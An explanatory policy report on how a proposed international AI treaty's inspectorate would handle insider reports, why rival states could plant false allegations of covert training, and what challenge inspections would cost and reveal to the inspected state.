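# Incentives for Rival States to Plant False Allegations of AI Treaty Violations

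## How would an insider's report reach the inspectors of an AI treaty?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit or declare the development of advanced AI, with checks on whether they comply. No such treaty existed in December 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI, has published two versions of a draft treaty. Both rely partly on workers in AI laboratories and data centres to tell an international inspectorate if their employer or government breaks the rules.

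In an insider report, someone who says they have worked inside the accused project or company alleges a violation. An honest insider can be mistaken and set off a false alarm, which is an accusation or finding against a state that has complied. A planted report is a story that a state or other sponsor has made up, or has induced someone to tell, knowing it to be false. A fabricator is a source who invents information, with or without a sponsor. The accuser is the state behind an allegation, openly or secretly, and the target is the state it accuses. An accuser might plant a report to burden the target with inspections, learn its secrets, discredit the inspectorate or excuse its own withdrawal from the treaty.

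### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China lead the world in AI, so a treaty without them would achieve little. Their governments have only begun to talk. Officials discussed AI at trade negotiations in September 2026, the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington for two days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. The presidents did agree on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel through which each government can alert the other to AI incidents.

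Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classed the two US-China AI arrangements as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps rivals take to try to avoid escalating by accident. Neither is arms control, and Lonergan pointed out that they include no enforcement or verification. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is for a government's warnings about its own country's models. An engineer could not use it to report her government, and there is not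 yet an agreed limit for that government to break.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted statements in which the White House promised the next US-China exchange on AI "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month, and no report of a meeting had turned up by 5 December. Inspections were probably not on the agenda anyway. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) expected the two sides to work on a shared definition of major risks, on rules for which incidents to report and how quickly, and on giving more countries a say.

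Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to check AI commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by scholars from China and the West, but they too acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Why the limits fall on computer chips

Nobody can reliably predict an AI system's abilities before it is trained, and software is hard to monitor. MIRI's drafters therefore chose to limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and to track the chips that supply it. The supply of those chips depends on a few companies. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML builds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips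 over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

The longer version of the draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid anyone to train a new system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or to add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one. The ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to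 keep the hardware in a declared and monitored facility. The drafters call these thresholds guesses.

A violation might be a covert training run (training above a treaty limit and hidden from the inspectorate), an undeclared stock of chips, a false declaration, or forbidden research into more efficient ways to train powerful systems. An allegation of a covert training run would be especially grave. Under Article II, the parties would assume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so an accuser would not have to prove the target's intent.

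### Who would notice a violation

The inspectorate would use states' declarations as its baseline. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would hand over a register of its larger chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count chips, install cameras and check what the chips were doing. These inspections would cover only declared sites, and a state that meant to cheat would leave a site off the register.

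A state's satellites, signals interception and other remote methods, known as national technical means, can find some hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. This leaves a gap, because 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, assuming they ran as efficiently as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate would need about two years.

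Insiders might reveal violations that other monitoring would miss. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, partly because they apply to many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to how a factory makes its chips. They would matter most for the ban on research, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new training method without satellites detecting it. Scher and colleagues add that people on a secret project may fear what they are building, and that the possibility of a leak would discourage cheating. They also found that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from their own governments, a weakness they think should be repaired. Inspectors would need insiders most where other evidence is thinnest, which would also make false claims by supposed insiders hard to disprove.

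### One report, step by step

Suppose an engineer believes that her employer keeps 1,000 AI chips in a building that her government has left off its register. Article X covers her case, and its wording is much the same in the paper and in the web version, MIRI's *Article X*. She could report to the inspectorate through a secure and confidential channel, anonymously if she wished, or through a national channel linked to it. She could also go straight to another state that has joined the treaty, and the same protections would cover her. The treaty would therefore allow a foreign intelligence service to be the first to hear her story and the one to pass it on.

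To qualify for protection, an insider must act "in good faith" and bring "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about some other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. Neither Article X nor the definitions in Article II explain these phrases, and the drafters name nobody to decide whether she qualifies. In ordinary usage, good faith describes her honesty and credibility describes her information, so she can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, an engineer whom an accuser has fooled with forged documents is acting in good faith when she reports them.

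If she qualifies, the treaty would bar her employer from dismissing or suing her and her government from imprisoning her, and no confidentiality agreement could stop her from disclosing the violation. Member states would offer her and her family asylum or humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and safe passage. Mistreating her would also violate the treaty. The drafters mention paying whistleblowers as a possible addition, but worry that governments may see this as paying citizens to defect.

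An insider's report would go to the inspectorate's analysts, the Information Consolidation division. They would also hold the registers and any intelligence that member states had chosen to share, so they could look up the building she describes and compare her account with satellite pictures of it. In the paper version, the inspectorate must then give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and the Chinese governments. If she works in either country, the government she is accusing will receive her report. Another paragraph of the same article requires the inspectorate to protect her identity, but perhaps a dozen people know about the building, and the report alone may be enough to identify her. The text does not reconcile the two duties. This looks like a plain defect, and it would deter real insiders far more than invented ones.

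The matter then goes from the analysts to the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The Council can ask for more information, drop the case or propose a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in response to a specific allegation. Any member state may also request a challenge inspection. A state that wants to complain openly may begin by demanding an explanation under Article XI of the paper version. The target then has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. But the Council can act on its analysts' work without a complaint from any state, so an accuser whose planted report convinced the analysts would never have to make the allegation in its own name.

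The two versions differ on the vote. The web version takes the Council's make-up from MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

| | Scher and colleagues | MIRI's web version |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency |
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
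| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Yearly limit in one country | 20, which the Council can change by consensus | 20, which the Council can change by majority |

Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory, because nothing in the articles on the Council or on inspections makes an accused member stand aside. No report against either country, planted or true, could therefore force an inspection. Other countries start without a Council seat and so could not block one. Under the majority rule, eight of 15 votes would be enough and no member would have a veto, so our engineer's report might lead to an inspection even of a superpower. An accuser with a Council seat might also get an inspection if it could persuade or pressure seven other governments. The majority rule is clearly better for catching a large state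 that cheats, but the consensus rule is closer to what Washington and Beijing might sign, and Scher and colleagues defend their two-member Council largely for that reason.

Once the Council has approved the inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, other states may watch the site, and officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The accused state and the state that requested the inspection choose inspectors acceptable to both from lists drawn up beforehand. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the accused state's secrets and pass on to the Council only what bears on the treaty. Older arms-control agreements also provide for managed access, which lets the accused state shield unrelated secrets while showing enough to answer the allegation. Neither version of Article X includes such rules.

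The limit of 20 inspections a year protects a country from endless visits, but inspections prompted by false alarms count towards it, leaving fewer for true reports. Article X also sets no penalty for frivolous or abusive requests, meaning those made without serious grounds or for a purpose other than checking compliance. The drafters modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have rules against such requests.

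If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the target give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Article XII of the paper version would also let any member state with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence sabotage or bomb the facility as a last resort, without waiting for the Council's finding. The Council would review the attack afterwards. The drafters don't define "credible" there either. Since they treat every unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, one persuasive insider report could in principle supply the evidence.

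## Why are claims of secret AI training cheap to make and hard to disprove?

An engineer who reports 1,000 undeclared chips needs an address, a number and a believable account of how she knows, and someone inventing the same story needs only those three things too. To disprove the claim, the accused state has to show that the building holds no such chips, that nobody moved them out before the inspectors arrived, that they aren't in another building, and that the chips it did declare were doing only the work it declared.

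*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. But it would need a great deal of varied evidence to prove that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work, and even then such a team might exist. A government could point to its laws and its prosecutions of offenders while secretly ordering the work they prohibit.

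How hard a false charge is to disprove depends on how precise it is. If it names an address, inspectors can visit and may disprove it within days. A charge that the chips are "somewhere in the western provinces" is nearly impossible to refute, but it gives inspectors no site to visit. A careful fabricator would probably name a real building that the target has legitimate reasons to keep closed, such as an intelligence agency's data center full of ordinary servers. The building would use a lot of power and need heavy cooling, so satellite images would seem to support the charge.

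### Why training leaves so little to find

Training a forbidden model takes the same chips and the same kind of building as training a permitted one. Harack and colleagues point out that computation is universal and interchangeable, so any suitable chip can do either job. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, and other intelligence may reveal which chips are in it, but neither shows what the chips are calculating.

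A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, borrows this comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe and places large AI clusters between silos and fermenters. The clusters are as conspicuous as silos, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

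A developer can also split up a training run. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the harder case, in which spreading a run out loses little efficiency, and consider a large project cut into a thousand small jobs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP divided that way would become jobs of 10²¹ FLOP, each of which would look too small to need the inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft. The jobs could run in different companies' data centres or in different countries. So when inspectors find nothing in one building, the accuser can reply that the work was happening elsewhere.

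Nuclear and chemical inspectors can look for material left behind. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that a cotton swipe can pick up years later, and nerve agents break down into compounds that a laboratory can recognise in soil. AI training is computation and leaves no such residue. When it ends, the chips are free for other work, and the developer can move the resulting file to another site. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Scher adds that researchers often leave a paper trail because they need records of their ideas and experiments. Those records could expose a violation, but their absence would do little to show that a laboratory had complied.

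To answer a charge in full, a state would have to open records that reveal more than whether the charge is true. Daley says a monitor might ask for chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and the training job itself. A rival could learn from these how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work, so it has a motive to demand access beyond checking the charge.

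An innocent state may therefore refuse inspection. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. But refusing makes a state look guilty, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as the nuclear non-proliferation system does. The presumption makes sense against cheats, who could otherwise simply refuse inspection, but it also means that an honest state facing a planted report must either reveal some of its secrets or damage its reputation.

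### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that the state lets the inspectors in and they find nothing. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the state is violating the treaty, and let c be the probability that the inspectors would find a real violation. Assume that they never report a violation that isn't there. A search can then come up empty in two ways. Either the state is cheating and the inspectors missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the state is honest, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pc. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the suspicion that remains is

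p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 20%, 200 of every 1,000 such cases are real violations. If c is 50%, the inspectors catch 100 of those violators and find nothing in the other 900 cases. The 100 violators they miss make up about 11% of those 900. If c is 90%, the inspectors catch 180 violators and miss 20, who make up about 2.4% of the 820 empty searches. The table gives the probability of a violation that remains after an empty search for some other values.

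| Suspicion before the search | c = 30% | c = 50% | c = 90% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

An empty search reduces suspicion to zero only if the inspectors were certain to find any violation, so a false charge can do lasting harm even when they find nothing. Suppose that other governments put the chance of cheating at 5% and a planted report raises it to 20%. (How far a report should move them when sources may lie is a harder question.) If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a real violation (c = 50%), an empty search would lower suspicion only to 11%, more than twice its original level. Bringing it back to 5% would require a c of about 79%.

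The value of c also depends on the charge. Inspectors who could open every door in the engineer's building would almost certainly notice 1,000 chips, which fill about 125 standard eight-chip servers. If the charge is only that the chips are in that building, c is close to 100% and the search nearly settles whether the charge is true. But suppose the charge is that the state has a secret cluster somewhere, and such a cluster would have only a 30% chance of being in this building. Then c is at most 30%, however thorough the inspectors are, and finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion only to about 15%. A second visit to the same building would hardly help, because a cluster the inspectors missed the first time is probably somewhere else.

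The formula doesn't determine how much suspicion a government should tolerate. Daley argues that this is always a political choice, and cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientist's calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

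Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size, and he expects the difficulties to reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads each state to restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools may make this worse, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. "We will not prove the negative," Daley concludes. He would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond, while stating openly how much doubt remains.

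The evidence for this loop comes from nuclear arms control, and Daley's agreement is hypothetical. He also has in mind domestic critics who exploit honest uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, for instance, critics correctly pointed out that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion, but they made the most generous assumptions about how easily a cheat could do this. A foreign fabricator could feed the same loop with a planted report. The report would work if it kept doubt above the level that the treaty's opponents would tolerate, even if it convinced nobody that the target was cheating.

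### What could clear the target

A state can still refute many specific charges if it prepares for them, and it could begin by counting its chips. Harack and colleagues observe that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less it could be using in secret. If a country with a million AI chips accounted for 99% of them, 10,000 would remain unexplained. If it accounted for 99.9%, 1,000 would remain, as many as in our engineer's report and still enough for a forbidden training run. Secret chip factories would make the count incomplete, though a country that puts its money and engineers into known factories has less of both for hidden ones.

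Inspectors can count chips reliably only if they can tell one from another. Some methods identify chips by cryptographic keys stored in them, which a state with physical access might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead used the chips' hardware fingerprints and re-identified up to 100% of them in small-scale tests. If the method works at larger scale, it might stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites.

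The next step is to check what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe several methods that work together roughly as follows. The operator keeps a log of the code, data and models its chips have run, in a form that reveals any later tampering. Inspectors choose parts of the logged training and repeat them on a separate, secure cluster. If the results match, those parts of the log are probably true. Inspectors also use power meters and other sensors in the data centre to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and compare this with the work in the log. If the chips did much more than the log accounts for, there may have been a hidden job. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, allow a similar comparison.

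Suppose an insider alleges that a declared data centre carried out a covert training run between March and May. Good logs and power records for those months could refute the story, and automated checks could spare the company from showing its code to a foreign inspector. But the state can't create these records afterwards, so the meters and logs must already have been running during those months.

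Harack and colleagues think that inspectors could also catch a major attempt to evade the rules by splitting up a run if they tested a random sample of small jobs. If a forbidden run consisted of 1,000 small jobs, and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs at random and recognised any piece of the run they saw, they would miss the whole run only about four times in 100,000. So c could be very high for work inside monitored data centres.

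Many of these tools don't exist yet or remain untested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. An operator might, for example, design code and data that pass the re-running test, or understate how efficiently its chips work and use the unreported capacity to run a second job. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

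Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and intelligence agencies already exist, so a treaty signed soon would have plenty of testimony but few instruments to check it against. Getting testimony before instruments is the worst order for a state that faces a false report. Joint testing before any treaty would shorten the gap between the two. Daley suggests that jointly trusted experts work through methods of evasion in advance, to make it harder for critics to manufacture a new technical controversy whenever agreement is near. He also wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. He concedes that nobody has shown that such systems can work against a hostile government.

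Whether inspectors can disprove a claim depends more on the size of the alleged cluster than on any of these tools. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for training runs that use thousands of chips for months. A small hidden cluster has no meters or logs to check, so inspectors would have to find it first.

Claims of secret research are even harder to disprove. Scher cites a study that found developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He calls computing on that scale "effectively undetectable". Inspectors could catch some forbidden research by reviewing training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, but only once a developer used the research there. A state that passed the review might still be doing research in secret.

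Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts. If a project had few human staff, few honest colleagues could contradict a false insider. An accuser who wanted an accusation to last would therefore do better to allege secret research than a giant training run.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

A public dispute about the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how long such a claim can stay unsettled. The dispute concerned American export controls, not a treaty, and nobody had a right to inspect anything. There is no evidence that anyone planted the claim.

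DeepSeek had published an unusual amount about its V3 model. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, cited the main figures in testimony for the science committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on NVIDIA's H800 chips, which comes to about $5.6 million at an estimated $2 an hour. It also disclosed that it had used 2,048 chips, so training would have taken about 57 days. NVIDIA had adapted the H800 from the H100 to comply with the export rules, but Washington banned it too in October 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had also said it had 10,000 older A100 chips from before the controls.

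In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model rivaled the best American systems, and US technology shares plunged. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He said DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports both remarks without any supporting evidence. It also quotes an investment strategist who doubted that anyone could have built such a model with weaker chips, but an honest developer with better methods would have surprised people too. Sherwood News judged most of the suspicions to be speculation. It noted that smugglers had reportedly brought H100s into China, but that there was no evidence DeepSeek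 had done so. NVIDIA, which had an interest in selling to China, described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

Within days, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gave a more careful estimate. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". Its estimate included about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s and many more of the weaker H20, which NVIDIA could still sell in China. heise online's *DeepSeek* gave the H20 figure as 30,000, said that the H100s came from the grey market, and suggested that Wang might have mixed up the different Hopper chips. That explanation is plausible, but the free part of *DeepSeek Debates* does not give the detailed basis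 for its numbers.

DeepSeek's figures, even if true, could not settle the matter because they covered only the chips used to train one model, while Wang was talking about all the chips the company had. A company that trained a model on 2,048 chips could still own 50,000. To refute him, DeepSeek would have had to open its whole inventory to inspection, along with its parent company's, since the two shared hardware.

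In February 2026 an American official made a new charge, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. Washington does not allow NVIDIA to sell these chips, the generation after Hopper, to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew, according to the version in Arab News. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, in The Standard, adds that the official expected DeepSeek to claim it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Because the official had already predicted that DeepSeek would remove the signs, their absence would not have helped to clear the company.

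In a July post on X, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* provided technical evidence. Before training starts, a developer's software fills the model with random-looking numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the type of chip. Traces of the pattern survive training in the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. These companies publish their weights, so Unemployment Labs could look for the traces. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said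 which hardware they used. It also matched DeepSeek's V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Blackwell chips, far more strongly than chance would explain. This supports the officials' charges, although it doesn't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The method would be less useful under a treaty, because a state would be very unlikely to publish the weights of a secret model.

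The January 2025 claim is still unresolved. DeepSeek-V3 has the Hopper fingerprint, which is consistent with the company's account, and Unemployment Labs estimated that training it took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But an H800 leaves the same fingerprint as an H100, and no one can tell from a model's weights how many other chips its developer owns.

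## What does a rival gain by forcing an inspection?

An inspection prompted by a planted report harms the target even if the inspectors find no violation. Staff have to stop their work, chips may stand idle, and outsiders may see the target's secrets. An accuser probably wants the secrets more than the disruption, most of which a large AI developer could withstand.

### What an inspection costs the target

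Nobody has carried out a challenge inspection of an AI data centre, so the closest guide is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose procedure MIRI's drafters borrowed. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts talked through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical complex. Thirty inspectors would arrive with six tonnes of equipment and work around the clock for up to 84 hours. They would watch the gates, interview managers and go through log books, overtime sheets and invoices. The site would have to supply escorts for each group of inspectors and prepare a roughly three-hour briefing.

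At a data centre, the engineers who run the chips would do much of this work, which would delay their own projects. Lawyers would be busy too. Tucker notes that if the owners of an American site refuse access, the government needs a separate criminal warrant for each of them. A data centre may require several, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the computing time. The experts also expected the first challenge inspection to attract heavy press coverage. Customers who read that inspectors were looking for a covert training run might leave because they worried about their own data, or about losing service if the charge proved true.

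Idle chips are easier to price. As an illustration, suppose that the target has 100,000 AI chips in one cluster, that an hour of each chip's time is worth $2, and that an inspection stops all of them for 48 hours. The loss is

100,000 × $2 × 48 = $9.6 million

Twenty such inspections, the most that MIRI's draft would normally allow in one country each year, would cost $192 million. All the inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes with two of them.

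| Chips stopped | Hours | One inspection | Twenty inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84 | $16.8 million | $336 million |
| All | 48 | $9.6 million | $192 million |
| 5% | 48 | $480,000 | $9.6 million |
| None | Any | $0 | $0 |

The loss depends most on the share of chips that stop. The true price of a chip-hour might be $1 or $4 rather than $2, but the share could be anything from none to all. Inspectors can count servers and read logs while the chips keep running. They would have to switch machines off to open them, but could do so a few racks at a time. Even in the chemical exercise, the experts expected the host to suggest routes and times that minimised the burden on the plant. Stopping every chip would make sense mainly if inspectors feared that a forbidden job was still running and that the operator would delete the evidence.

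Even $192 million is small compared with the roughly $3.1 billion that the cluster's 100,000 H100s would cost at the price Scher and colleagues gave. The accuser would also have to direct all twenty inspections at the same cluster, and the Executive Council would surely become suspicious long before the twentieth. The delay might hurt the rival more than the expense, since twenty 48-hour stops add up to 40 days. But a treaty that capped training would remove much of the reason to delay a rival, because neither side could lawfully race to train a larger model.

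A forced inspection would also cost the inspectorate money. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, had no separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002, so each one would have taken money from routine visits. An accuser that was itself cheating might value having fewer routine visits more than having the target's chips sit idle.

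### Why access can be dangerous

Arms races are expensive, yet states seldom agree to limit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to show that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival defeat that state.

They set this out in a model with two states. One might arm in secret, while the other monitors it and can respond with force or by arming itself. If we leave out the discount that both states apply to future gains, the first state will keep the deal when

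[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the monitors detect work that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

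With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 22%. If G doubles to 80, that threshold rises to about 67%. A state that expected superintelligence to be decisive would therefore need very close monitoring to trust a rival's promise not to build it.

Closer monitoring deters cheating, but it also lets the monitoring state learn more about how to win a conflict. Above some level of monitoring, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The two states can agree only if the lowest level that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe for the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman argue that no level meets both conditions when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the activity it has agreed to limit.

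Planted reports would make the problem worse, because an accuser could pick a building for its secrets and then invent a violation there. Coe and Vaynman assume in their basic model that monitors never mistake compliance for cheating. They add that a modest rate of such mistakes would change little, but that a high rate would make a deal hard to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

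### What an inspector might learn about AI

A model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a thief would have the finished model without paying to train it. Inspectors don't need access to the weights if they only count chips, but to repeat parts of a logged training run they need the code, the data and saved versions of the model. The secure cluster where they repeat it would therefore become an obvious target for spies.

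Training methods are harder to guard, because an inspector can remember what she learns. She might notice how a company divides its work among chips, or which experiments it repeats. Daley warns that even summary reports to inspectors could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

A military planner could use the layout of a cluster's power lines and cooling to decide where to strike, and MIRI's draft would let states bomb a facility as a last resort. Coe and Vaynman see a similar concern in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information for the United States.

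An inspection may also expose a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A state that had fallen behind in AI might likewise refuse inspections to keep others from learning how few working chips it had.

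Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger by limiting what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Automated checks of training logs might do a similar job for AI.

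### How Washington used the inspectors in Iraq

American intelligence agencies used UN inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. The UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. The inspections did not begin with a false charge, and Iraq did hide most of its biological programme for years.

The spying grew out of help that the inspectors had asked for. According to TIME, UNSCOM appealed to member states in 1992, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and told the CIA that the units guarding Saddam were also hiding weapons material. UNSCOM decided to listen to their radios. An American inspector, Scott Ritter, obtained scanners from Israel, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM thought this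 too dangerous. In March 1998, agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and planted automatic listening devices that sent intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency.

Intercepting Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons would also yield information about Saddam's bodyguards. In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the month before. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government replied that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, passed on the information that concerned disarmament, and kept the rest.

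A second operation came to light in March. When UNSCOM installed a video link to its remote cameras in 1996, American technicians hid antennas in the equipment to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says The Washington Post's report differed from earlier ones because UNSCOM had not known about the antennas and the intercepted material had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. A spokesman denied that Washington had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

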